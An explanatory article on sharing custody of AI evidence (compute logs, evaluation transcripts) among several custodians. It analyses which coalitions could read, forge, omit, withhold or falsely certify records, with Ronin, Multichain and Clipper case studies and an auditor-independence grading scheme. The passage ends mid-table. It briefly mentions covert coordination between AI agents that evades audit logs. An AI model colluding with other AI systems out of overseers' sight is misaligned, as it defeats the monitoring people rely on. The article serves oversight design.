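# Non-collusion among separated custodians of verifiable AI evidence

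## What separated custody of AI evidence is

Separated custody of AI evidence is an arrangement in which several parties, called *custodians*, each hold part of the records about an AI system, a key to those records, or the means of checking them, so that no party can read, forge, erase or withhold the records alone. The records cover how a developer trained and tested the system and what happened once it was running. They count as *verifiable AI evidence* if an outsider can check them for alteration. Every such arrangement relies on a *non-collusion assumption*, the premise that fewer than a stated number of custodians will work together against its purpose. A *coalition* is a set of parties that act together, and it may include the developer.

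### The records and who holds them

Most of the evidence is of four kinds. A compute log records which work ran on which AI chips, when and for how long. An outsider could use it to estimate the size of a training run or to detect an unannounced one. Hashes of model checkpoints are fingerprints of the copies of a model that a developer saves during training. An assessor can use them to confirm that the model it tested is the one later sold. Evaluation transcripts contain a test's tasks and the model's answers, so a second assessor can check whether the published score follows from them. Incident logs record malfunctions, misuse and break-ins, and when staff learned of each. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors of the leading developers to see this sort of material, as well as model internals, training processes, the allocation of compute,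 governance records and interviews with staff.

The developer produces nearly all of these records, and the simplest course is to leave them where they are, but the developer also has the most to lose from them. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the results in other industries, and they note that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or held back negative findings. Publishing everything would remove the doubt, but they accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential. A compute log, for example, reveals a research strategy, and the transcript of a test for dangerous knowledge may contain the dangerous answers.

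Giving the whole file to one outsider still requires trusting that outsider. An audit firm with sole custody could leak the file, lose it, or remove an awkward page to please the client who pays its fees. A government agency has no such client, but it could use the file for purposes the developer never agreed to, and Brundage and colleagues also warn against relying entirely on governments for technical expertise, capacity and agility. They propose making auditors more trustworthy through disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, and rules that let only part of an audit team see certain material, on site and under a nondisclosure agreement. Separated custody instead reduces how much trust any one holder needs.

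### Origins in computer security and arms control

The idea of separating custody predates the AI industry. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles for protecting stored information, including "separation of privilege", which holds that a mechanism requiring two keys is more robust than one requiring a single key. They credited this observation to the computer scientist Roger Needham, who made it in 1973. Different people, organisations or programs can each hold one of the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to expose the information. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command. They offered all eight principles as warnings to designers, not as absolute rules.

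Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a harder case, the monitoring of underground nuclear tests, in which each of two parties expects the other to cheat. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), checking a complete test ban takes seismic stations between 100 and 1,000 kilometres apart, so some of them have to stand inside large countries such as the United States and the Soviet Union. Sandia built an unattended station for this purpose in the late 1970s. The monitoring state has reason to fear that the host will alter the readings before they leave the country. The host wants to read whatever the station sends, because the foreign equipment might be transmitting more than seismic data. But if the host also holds the secret that authenticates the readings, it can forge them.

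Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, chained together two or more private authentication channels so that each participant had to trust only the part he had contributed. Everyone could read all of the data at any time. According to Simmons's abstract, no party, "nor collusion of fewer than all of the parties", could produce a forgery that escaped detection, and no party acting alone could reduce the others' confidence in the data. An outside arbiter could also verify that the data were authentic, which matters when host and monitor accuse each other. The need for mutual trust in monitoring equipment continued after the Cold War. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, starts from the same requirement that host and monitoring party both trust the equipment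 that measures the host's nuclear material.

Simmons called his result a complete technical solution, and it was complete under his assumptions that a sound system for acquiring the data already existed and that the only way to cheat was to forge, modify or retransmit the data. It does not cover a seismometer placed on the wrong hillside, or a false entry that someone types into a compute log before anything authenticates it. In Simmons's case, the readings could be open to every participant, whereas an AI developer's records have to stay closed to most people most of the time. The custodians of AI evidence therefore have to control who reads the records as well as who could change them.

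### Hashes, signatures, keys and thresholds

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a fixed, public procedure computes from data. If one character of the data changes, the fingerprint changes, and nobody can feasibly work back from the fingerprint to the data or construct a second file with the same fingerprint. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early relative, again suggested by Needham. Some systems put every password through a transformation that was hard to invert and stored only the result. When a user typed the password, the system transformed it again and compared the two results. In the same way, the holder of a published hash can recognise a compute log without having seen it before.

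A *commitment* is a published value, usually a hash, that binds its author to data disclosed later. For example, a developer could publish the hash of a log in March and disclose the log itself in December, and anyone could then recompute the hash and compare. If the data are easy to guess, such as a yes or no or the number of chips in use, an outsider could hash every likely answer until one matched. To prevent this, the author adds a long random number to the data before hashing and discloses both later. The commitment shows that the log has not changed since March, but it is not evidence that the log was accurate then.

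A *digital signature* ties a document to a signer. The signer computes it from the document with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer signed exactly that document. With methods that depend on one shared secret, anyone who can check an authenticating mark can also make one. That weakness may be tolerable between two parties, but for monitoring by many states, Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended the public-key method.

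Hashes and signatures protect data against change but do little to hide it. Hiding data requires encryption, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the usually reversible scrambling of data according to a secret key. An *encryption key* is the value that controls the scrambling. In some systems, the same key also restores the data. Others use a separate decryption key to restore it, and only that key must be kept secret, so the encryption key can be public. A *key share* is one custodian's part of a secret key.

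A *t-of-n threshold* is a rule under which any t of n custodians can act and any t−1 cannot. The strictest version requires all n. Simmons and Meadows (1995), in *The Role of Trust in Information Integrity Protocols*, trace the rule to Blakley and Shamir, who independently found ways to divide a secret so that any k of n people can recover it and no k−1 can. Simmons and Meadows also argue that two participants, each of doubtful trustworthiness alone, may be acceptable if a protocol forces them to act jointly. It is therefore enough to find several custodians whose failings are unlikely to coincide, which is a weaker requirement than finding an incorruptible one but must still be met.

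### A hypothetical compute log

Suppose an AI developer rents its chips from a cloud provider. At the end of each day, the developer compiles a compute log, adds a random number, and publishes a signed hash of the result. It then encrypts the log. The cloud provider, an audit firm, a university, a regulator and a non-profit each hold one share of the decryption key. Under a 3-of-5 threshold, opening the log requires shares from any three of these custodians.

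Nine months later, a newspaper alleges that the developer secretly carried out a large training run in March. The audit firm, the university and the regulator agree that the allegation meets the conditions for opening the file. They combine their shares, decrypt the logs for March, recompute the hashes and compare them with the published ones. If the hashes match, these are the logs the developer committed to in March, and the custodians can search them for the run.

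The example leaves open who generates and divides the key, and who stores the encrypted logs. Whoever generates the key briefly holds all of it, unless the method avoids this. Simmons and Meadows call the question of who sets up a protocol critical, but set it aside. If only the developer stores the logs, it can delete them, leaving nothing for five key shares to decrypt.

### Five wrongs a coalition can commit

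The phrase "3-of-5" suggests that it takes three dishonest custodians to defeat the arrangement. That is true of some kinds of dishonesty only.

The threshold exists to prevent *reading*, in which three custodians pool their shares without authority and learn what the developer has been doing. This does not change the published hashes, so the developer may never find out, and no one can recall a copy once it has left custody.

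*Forging* means altering a record, or making up a false one, and passing it off as genuine. Key shares do not help a forger, because a key that opens a log cannot change a hash the public already has. The forgery must therefore happen before publication. In the example, this requires the developer and perhaps the cloud provider, whose own records of chip use would otherwise contradict the log. Two parties are therefore enough to forge a record, and one of them is not a custodian.

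*Omitting* means keeping an event out of the record from the start. If the developer runs the March job on chips that the log does not cover, every hash still matches, because the hashes cover only recorded events. The developer may again need only the cloud provider to stay silent, and if it owns the chips, it may not need anyone else.

*Withholding* means that the record exists but those who should produce it will not. Custodians can refuse to contribute their shares or destroy them, and if three of the five do so, the remaining two cannot open the log. Raising the threshold, the number of shares needed to open the log, makes unauthorised reading harder but withholding easier.

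*Falsely certifying* means vouching for a record that does not deserve it. For example, the audit firm might announce that it checked the March logs and found no undisclosed run, when it found one or never looked. The public cannot read the logs, so it must rely on the firm's word. One custodian can do this alone, unless another custodian reads the same logs and is free to contradict the first.

Saltzer and Schroeder used a shorter list. They reported that security specialists sorted violations into unauthorised release, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, which correspond roughly to reading, forging and withholding. Omission and false certification do not fit easily into these categories because Saltzer and Schroeder were writing about information already inside a computer, with an owner who wanted it kept safe. The owner of AI evidence may have a motive to corrupt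 it, and the people who rely on it may never see it.

### Collusion and three things that resemble it

Three custodians collude when they agree to open the log, or to keep it shut, against the rules they accepted. Their shares can also come under one party's control, or fail together, without any such agreement.

One route is coercion through a court order, a threat to staff or a government demand. This can extract shares from custodians who would all prefer to refuse, and who may not know that the others have received the same demand. Common ownership is a less visible route. If one investor acquires control of both the cloud provider and the audit firm, that investor controls two of the five shares, although the list of custodians has not changed.

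Simmons and Meadows gave a formal account of how such ties weaken a shared-control scheme. If A and B can perform an action only jointly, and A trusts B enough to give B his proxy, B can now act alone. Ties of this kind can never strengthen a scheme, because everyone who could act before still can, and some smaller or different group may now be able to as well. Simmons and Meadows also assume that if X trusts Y and Y trusts Z, X trusts Z. In the hypothetical log, suppose the university finds key management tiresome and lets the audit firm act for it, and the audit firm keeps its own keys in an account that the cloud provider administers and could use. The cloud provider can now exercise three shares, enough to reach the threshold alone, even though neither the university nor the audit firm meant any harm. Some proxies do not weaken the scheme. If A can act with either B or C, and B lets C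 act for him, the scheme is exactly as strong as before.

The last route is shared error. If all five custodians keep their shares with the same software, one fault in it could expose or destroy every share. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a principle for this, "least common mechanism", which is that designers should minimise the machinery that all users depend on, partly because each shared mechanism is a possible path for information between users. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one cause, such as a shared owner or a shared software fault, defeats several custodians at once.

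Collusion, software faults and state compulsion call for different remedies. Heavy penalties and rewards for informers may discourage custodians from conspiring, but they do nothing about a software fault and are weak protection against a state that can compel disclosure. Even if five custodians keep every promise, so that the non-collusion assumption holds, an outsider may still read the log.

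## Deciding which coalitions the arrangement must withstand

The five wrongs (reading, forging, omitting, withholding and falsely certifying) need different coalitions, so a designer or reviewer looks for the smallest coalition that could commit each one. The search starts with each party acting alone, moves on to pairs and then larger groups, and stops at the first party or group that could commit the wrong.

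The list of parties should include the custodians, the developer, the owner of the chips, whoever generated the key, whoever stores the encrypted records, and any outside firm that administers a custodian's accounts. Parties under one owner count as one party. A custodian that acts for another counts as holding both shares.

### The coalition table

Suppose the hypothetical compute log has five custodians, including the cloud provider and the audit firm, and a 3-of-5 threshold. Suppose also that nobody ever held the whole key, that the developer keeps the only copy of the encrypted logs, and that only the audit firm examines what the custodians open. The smallest coalitions are then as follows.

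| Wrong | Smallest coalition | Size | What would enlarge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Any three custodians, once they have a copy of the encrypted log | 3 | A higher threshold |
| Forging | The developer and the cloud provider, before the developer publishes the hash | 2 | Another record of chip use, kept by someone else |
| Omitting | The developer and the cloud provider, or the developer alone if it uses chips that the log does not cover | 2 or 1 | A log that covers all the developer's chips |
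| Withholding | Any three custodians, or the developer alone, by deleting the encrypted logs | 3 or 1 | Copies of the encrypted logs in other hands and, against the custodians, a lower threshold |
| Falsely certifying | The audit firm | 1 | A second reader who is free to contradict the first |

The threshold affects only reading and withholding. Nine custodians with a threshold of five would make the key much harder to misuse, but two parties could still forge a log and one could still misreport it. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would therefore use one of these smaller coalitions instead of seeking key shares. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) likewise grades an audit's independence by its weakest aspect, because an adversary who can choose where to attack needs only one weak point.

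A safeguard against one abuse can make another easier. Giving each custodian a copy of the encrypted logs stops the developer from destroying them, but it also gives three disloyal custodians everything they need to read them.

The size of a coalition also doesn't indicate who would want to join it. Reading harms the developer, so the likely instigator is a competitor or a foreign government. The other four wrongs can benefit the developer, which may be paying the audit firm and is a customer of the cloud provider. A provider that would never leak a client's secrets might still keep quiet about an unlisted job. Each row therefore needs its own judgement about who might collude, and a good custodian for one row can be a poor choice for another.

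No design withstands all parties colluding, so the designer has to write down which coalitions the arrangement resists and which they assume will not form. In the example, the designer could fairly say that no two custodians can open the logs, but that the developer and the cloud provider together can falsify them, the developer alone can destroy them, and the audit firm alone can misreport them. This arrangement may satisfy a developer worried about leaks, but a regulator looking for secret training runs should reject it.

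### Secrecy against availability

For the two wrongs that the threshold governs, the coalition sizes follow from t and n. Any t custodians can open the log, so t traitors can read it. An opening is blocked if at least n − t + 1 custodians refuse or are unable to contribute, because at most t − 1 then remain.

The number of custodians needed to read the evidence, t, and the number needed to block access, n − t + 1, always add up to n + 1. With five custodians, three can read and three can block under 3-of-5, four can read and two can block under 4-of-5, and all five are needed to read but one can block under 5-of-5. Raising t improves secrecy but reduces availability, and improving both requires a larger n. An arrangement that must withstand r would-be readers and, separately, b missing or obstructive custodians needs at least r + b + 1 custodians. Withstanding two of each requires five custodians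 and a threshold of three.

Election systems face the same choice, because many of them split the key that decrypts the votes among several trustees. In the simplest version, every trustee's key is needed, so losing one stops the count. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes a remedy for three trustees sitting around a table, in which each gives a copy of its key to the trustee on its left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys between them, which turns a 3-of-3 arrangement into a 2-of-3. The count can now survive the loss of one trustee, but two trustees are enough to read the votes.

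Some invented numbers show how steep the trade is. Suppose that each custodian turns traitor with probability 0.05 and, separately, loses its share with probability 0.05, and that no custodian's behaviour or luck affects another's. If p is the probability that one custodian turns traitor, the probability of illicit reading is the binomial sum

P(reading) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from t to n,

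where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i custodians from n. The probability of losing the log is the same sum with the probability of a lost share in place of p, starting from i = n − t + 1.

| Arrangement | Illicit reading | Loss of the log |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.000125 | 0.143 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.00725 | 0.00725 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.00116 | 0.00116 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00003 | 0.0226 |
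| 4-of-7 | 0.00019 | 0.00019 |

Under 3-of-3, illicit reading requires all three custodians to be traitors, which has probability 0.05³. But the log survives only if all three keep their shares, so the probability of loss is 1 − 0.95³, almost three times that with a single custodian. Lowering the threshold to two cuts the risk of loss to about a twentieth but makes illicit reading 58 times as likely. Moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-5 cuts both risks to about a sixth, but requires finding, paying and supervising two more custodians.

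The last column understates the risk of withholding, because a custodian can also refuse. If every traitor refuses, each custodian has a 0.0975 probability of failing to contribute, through disloyalty or a lost share. Under 3-of-5, the probability that three or more fail then rises to about 0.008, seven times the figure in the table. This requires no conspiracy, since one refusal and two lost shares are enough to prevent the log from being opened.

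A probability of 0.05 also needs a stated time period. If each custodian has a 0.05 chance per year of secretly handing over its share, and the same shares stay in use for ten years, each custodian's chance grows to about 0.40. The chance that someone has collected three of the five shares is then about 0.32. A designer who expects to keep training records for a decade should calculate the risk over the whole decade, or replace the shares periodically so that old copies become useless.

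### When one event turns several custodians

The binomial sum multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the custodians fail independently. It would leave out, for example, a 1% chance that a single event turns three or more of them together, such as a takeover, a secret court order, or a malicious update to shared software. The software case is realistic because, according to Benaloh and colleagues, election trustees typically all use identical software, and a corrupted version could show them everything they expect to see while leaking every secret.

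For the 3-of-5 arrangement, the probability of illicit reading becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 0.011. This is almost ten times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from the single event. Adding custodians barely helps if the event reaches them too. Going from 3-of-5 to 5-of-9 then reduces the risk only from 0.011 to 0.010. Without the event, the same change reduces the risk by a factor of about 35, from 0.00116 to 0.000033.

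Limiting how many custodians the takeover can capture works much better. If it could capture only two of the five, the plotters would still need one of the other three, and the total risk would fall to about 0.0026 with the same number of custodians and the same threshold. So no single owner, government, supplier or administrator should be able to capture t custodians or disable n − t + 1. With a 3-of-5 key, each should be able to capture or disable at most two.

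Reliability engineers use a standard model for such events, the *beta-factor model*. It divides the failures of a component, such as one of several backup pumps, into those that affect it alone and those that affect it and all the others at once. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of its failures that are shared. If each component fails with probability p, all of them fail together with probability at least βp, however many there are.

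Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to AI systems that audit other AI systems and may share a model family, tools or hosting with them. In their version, a shared component causes every auditor to miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability q. The fault escapes all k auditors with probability

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and γ remains. Beta is γ divided by one auditor's total probability of missing the fault.

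The same arithmetic applies to key shares. The 1% event, if it turns all five custodians, corresponds to a beta of about 0.17. Ghanem and Al-Bander report that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, expects a beta of roughly 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable equipment of diverse design. They also derive a beta of about 0.46 from a panel of nine language models, drawn from seven model families and used as judges. If each custodian's total chance of turning traitor is 0.05, betas of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.46 put the risk of illicit reading under 3-of-5 at about 0.0014, 0.0035 and 0.023. The last is almost half the risk of relying on one custodian. None of these three betas comes from people or organisations holding keys, so they show how much the risk depends on beta, but not what beta is for custodians.

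### Failing together without any contact

Custodians with no common owner, supplier or government may still not be independent. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption of independence for software. Some engineers wanted to run several separately written versions of a critical program and accept the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

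Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated cases. In 1984, Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million more cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already gone through several million tests.

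The programs were individually very reliable: six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

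About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates is a poor explanation. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same mistake.

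Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program, and that most of the programmers were students with less than a year of outside programming experience. They concluded only that redundancy may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. No more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed on the same case, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time.

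The experiment is relevant to honest mistakes, which can lead to false certification and lost shares, but it is not evidence about deliberate betrayal, because programs cannot take bribes. Three reviewers who have never met may all miss the same well-disguised training run in a compute log because it would be hard for anyone to spot. A second reviewer still helps, but two clean reports are weaker evidence than multiplying the reviewers' error rates would suggest.

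### The missing collusion rate

Nobody has measured how often custodians of AI evidence collude. The 0.05 and the 1% in the calculations above are invented, and no record of past arrangements exists from which to estimate real values. Ghanem and Al-Bander have the same difficulty with AI auditors. They describe their parameters as "declared rather than estimated" and say that the failure rates of individual shared components cannot be estimated today. They also assume that the parties do not collude outside the channels included in the model.

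Even good data on pairs of custodians would not show how likely a larger group is to fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two models in which a single reviewer misses 10% of faults and two reviewers both miss 4.94%. In the first model, a shared cause makes every reviewer miss certain faults, while in the second, faults only vary in difficulty. With nine reviewers, 4.64% of faults escape all nine in the first model and 0.94% in the second, and adding more reviewers keeps helping only in the second. Telling the models apart would require observing groups of at least three.

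Very small probabilities are even harder to confirm. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. A figure such as 0.000125 for a 3-of-3 key means one illicit reading in 8,000 arrangements. Far fewer than 8,000 comparable arrangements exist to observe, and a successful illicit reading may never be detected.

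The calculation is more useful in reverse, starting from a target such as keeping the risk of illicit reading under 3-of-5 below 1%, and working out what would have to be true to meet it. If the custodians are independent, each one's chance of colluding over the life of the records must be below about 10%. If a single event could make three of them collude, its probability must also be well below 1%. A regulator or developer can argue about these two conditions using contracts, ownership records and the law of the countries involved, but would have no basis for defending a figure like 0.00116. The second condition is usually harder to satisfy because it depends on connections between custodians that they may not know about.

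## Checking that the custodians are really separate

A list of five custodians shows who agreed to hold a share of the key, but other people may be able to use those shares. In *MPC-based key management*, a talk on keys split among several machines, Pagter (2020) calls control over the individual machines "fundamental but often ignored". In one of his two examples, a single enterprise owns every machine. Splitting the key can still protect it from an attacker who breaks into one machine, but not from the enterprise.

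An arrangement therefore has two thresholds. The *nominal threshold* is the number of custodians that its rules require. The *real threshold* is the smallest number of people or organisations that could supply the required shares in practice. The real threshold was lower than the nominal one at the Ronin bridge, at Multichain and in the US government's Clipper chip plan. The keys at Ronin and Multichain approved payments instead of opening records, but the t-of-n rule works the same way for both uses.

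### Ronin: five signatures from one company

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its online game, Axie Infinity. Customers moved money on and off the blockchain through a bridge, and nine validators, each with its own signing key, approved the transfers. According to Ronin's *Community Alert*, the bridge recognised a withdrawal once five validators had signed. On 23 March 2022, an intruder obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

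Ronin's *Back to Building*, the company's own account of the theft, traces all five signatures to Sky Mavis's systems. Sky Mavis ran four of the validators that signed, and the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, ran the fifth. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic, the DAO let it sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. They ended this practice in December, but nobody revoked the permission. The following March, the intruder compromised one Sky Mavis employee, entered the company's systems and used the old permission to get the fifth signature.

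The nominal threshold was five of nine validators, but Sky Mavis alone could meet it. It controlled four validators and had a forgotten permission to act for a fifth. Without that permission, it would have needed one other organisation. The permission was a proxy of the kind that Simmons and Meadows had analysed.

Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. It then said it would require eight of nine signatures (Fortune, 2022). An intruder with the same five signatures would have needed three more under that rule, but any two validators could have blocked a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis, which ran four, could have blocked one alone. The company also planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100, but extra validators increase the number of separate parties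 an intruder must compromise only if Sky Mavis cannot sign for them.

### Multichain: twenty-one nodes in one account

Multichain ran bridges between more than 80 blockchains. Before it collapsed, Lavi_54 and dabar_90 described it in *Cross-Chain Gauges & Ecosystem Assessment* as a network of 21 nodes, each with part of the private key, in which a majority of eleven had to sign. Multichain claimed that different organisations, institutions and individuals ran the nodes. Lavi_54 and dabar_90 noted that many of the operators belonged to Multichain's own team, but still described the system as depending on the honesty of eleven nodes.

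On 21 May 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun. According to a company statement that Binance republished, the node operators then found their access keys no longer worked. The node servers all ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could enter. In June, his family logged in with information from his home computer. On 7 July, someone moved customers' assets to unknown addresses, and two days later Zhaojun's sister moved the rest to addresses she controlled, reportedly to protect it. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* puts the two transfers at $130 million and about $107 million.

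Signing nominally required eleven of 21 nodes, but anyone who could log in to one cloud account could meet that threshold alone. That person could also block a signature by locking out every operator at once, though blocking one should have taken eleven refusals.

This is the company's own version of events, and the litigation that followed did not test it. One customer, the Fantom Foundation, alleged that Multichain's user agreement had promised nodes "incapable of one-person control". In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the High Court of Singapore awarded Fantom about $2.2 million. But the defendants had not taken part, and the judge made no finding on the merits of the allegations.

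Several firms had audited Multichain's code, and a public dashboard listed the nodes and their status. But a dashboard looks the same whether one person rents the servers for 21 working nodes or 21 people do. The cloud provider's invoices would have shown who was renting them.

### Clipper: two agencies in one branch of government

The Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993, was meant to encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with a lawful wiretap decrypt them. Each chip had its own key, split into two components. The Department of Justice (1994) assigned one component to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and the other to the Treasury's Automated Systems Division. Decryption required both components, and one alone was no help, so the nominal threshold was two of two.

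Testifying to the Senate as head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, Harris (1994, *Statement of Jo Ann Harris*) called the two agencies "independent entities". She said it had made sense to choose from the executive branch, especially to get the system running. Her criteria included experience with sensitive material, knowledge of computers and communications, round-the-clock availability and a reputation for reliability. She did not list independence from the agencies that would request the keys, but she did note that the Treasury unit was not part of any Treasury law-enforcement agency.

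The real threshold depended on who was trying to read the calls. A thief or corrupt clerk would have had to get components from both agencies. A president could have obtained both through the executive branch alone, because both agencies answered to him. So did the federal investigators who would request the keys, the government lawyers who would confirm each federal request, and the Justice Department, which would monitor compliance. In a federal case, the judge who authorised the wiretap was the only participant outside the executive branch. This risk comes from the design and does not depend on any reported misuse of the keys.

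NIST had a further conflict of interest, because it had helped to develop Clipper and so had a stake in its success. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), by contrast, describes an escrow agent as a disinterested party outside the transaction, legally bound by the release rules and liable for misconduct or mistakes.

The executive branch also controlled the arrangement. According to *Alert–Admin. names escrow agents, no compromise on Clipper* (1994), the Justice Department maintained that the escrow procedures needed no legislation. So an administration could presumably have changed the procedures or the agents without asking Congress.

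By June 1994, a government working group was considering escrow agents outside the cabinet departments, according to NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994). EPIC, a privacy group, says in *Key Escrow* that later proposals gave spare keys to a "trusted third party" approved by the government. Under those proposals, the government would not have held the keys but would still have decided who could.

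### The vetting checklist

An ownership register would have linked Sky Mavis to four of the five signatures used in the Ronin bridge hack, but it would not have shown the permission that gave access to the fifth. A reviewer therefore has to look for every way one party could use, block or replace another's share.

| Check | Document or test that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Owner | Share registers and ownership filings, followed up to named people; for a body without shareholders, the rules on who elects its board |
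| Payer | Accounts and contracts that show each large source of income, including donations and free computing |
| Appointing power | The statute, charter or contract that names who chooses the custodian, and who chooses the staff with access to the share |
| Staff movement | A signed list of those staff with their past employers, shareholdings and current job negotiations, updated every year |
| Legal jurisdiction | A lawyer's opinion, for each country where the custodian, its staff or its share is located, on who could compel disclosure and whether they could do so secretly |
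| Cloud host | The invoice and account-owner record for the machine that stores the share, and a test of whether the host can read the share or only delete it |
| Software supplier | A list of the programs and versions that handle the share, compared with what the machine is running |
| Administrator accounts | A full export of who can log in, reset a password or sign for the custodian, followed by an attempt to use each outsider's access |
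| Replacement | The rule for removing a custodian, and a rehearsal that shows whose approval the system needs |

Documents are enough for some of these checks, but not for administrator accounts, because the people who write the documents may have forgotten a permission. A reviewer could ask each organisation in turn to open a dummy record using only its own staff and systems. If any of them succeeds, the threshold is not being enforced. Even this test might have missed the weakness at Ronin if nobody at Sky Mavis remembered the old permission, so the reviewer also needs the full export. The reviewer should repeat the checks after any change of owner, supplier or staff, and after any emergency in which one custodian helped another.

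Custodians should not complete their own checklists. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a provider of verification tools that graded its own independence, and they treat the result as a claim, not a determination. Their rule for missing answers is also useful: "unknown is not independent". If a custodian will not disclose who administers its account, the reviewer should assume it is the party whose control would most undermine the separation.

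Public disclosure can make some of the checks easier. NEAR, a blockchain network that splits its signing keys among several operators, publishes a live list of those operators. It also reports how many run their nodes inside a protected part of an Intel processor that can give outsiders evidence of which code is running. This evidence helps with the software check but does not show who pays an operator, and every operator that provides it depends on Intel.

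### Grading the auditor

The checklist covers who controls the key shares, but an auditor can also falsely certify a log without using anyone else's share. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme grades how independent an audit of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with limited supervision) is. Each audit gets three grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What it shares with the audited system | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
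|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited system or its operators | The same model version, tools and hosting | The audited system itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but with a different model version | The operator or the provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud host | A provider that invents records before committing to them |
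| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays it, with enforceable access | No AI model, or the auditor relies on fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Only someone who defeats the hardware that vouches for the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets a 3 for control, but the audit gets a 0 overall if the auditor uses the audited system's own model and relies on that system's account of itself.

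Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what different audits would find. Their conventional internal audit has a real audit team, a second AI agent from the same model family as the audited one, and logs kept by the provider. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of these misses have a shared cause. Both agents therefore miss 9% of all faults together, plus a very small number by coincidence. Among the faults that the audited agent missed, the second agent catches only 9.9%. Ghanem and Al-Bander then assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent catches:

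0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%.

This is the share of detectable faults (those that leave a trace in the provider's logs) that the audit finds. The model sets this share to zero for two other kinds of fault, an operator rewriting the log and covert coordination between the agents, on the assumption that ordinary logs would not show them.

The 5.9% figure follows from chosen parameters and was not measured in a real audit. Ghanem and Al-Bander get values from 2.0% to 15.7% when they vary the share of misses attributed to the shared cause from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%. The figure excludes anything the human team finds on its own.

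In the model, an external firm that uses the audited system's model family, but has tamper-evident records, surfaces 8.9% of the faults in its worst category. An internal team with different technology and hardware-attested records surfaces 51.6%. This favours better tools over a more independent auditor, but it depends on the internal team still reporting 60% of what it catches. A developer that wants to hide a training run could suppress every finding, which would reduce the internal team's figure to zero however good its tools were.

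The overall grade also leaves out a lot of information. That internal team gets a 1 overall, yet in the model it outperforms an audit that gets a 2 on all three measures and surfaces 45.8% in its worst category. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades.

The grades cannot reflect collusion outside the channels they cover, and Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that no such collusion happens. An auditor appointed and paid by a regulator still gets a 3 for control even if the developer has privately promised the auditor's lead partner a job. A reviewer would have to find that promise through the staff-movement check, and might not.

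### The five custodians of the compute log

Suppose that a reviewer completes the checklist for the hypothetical compute log and finds the following links.

| Check | Finding | Most shares one party can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | No two custodians have the same owner | 1 |
| Payer | The developer pays the cloud provider and the audit firm | 2 |
| Appointing power | The developer chose every custodian except the regulator | 4 |
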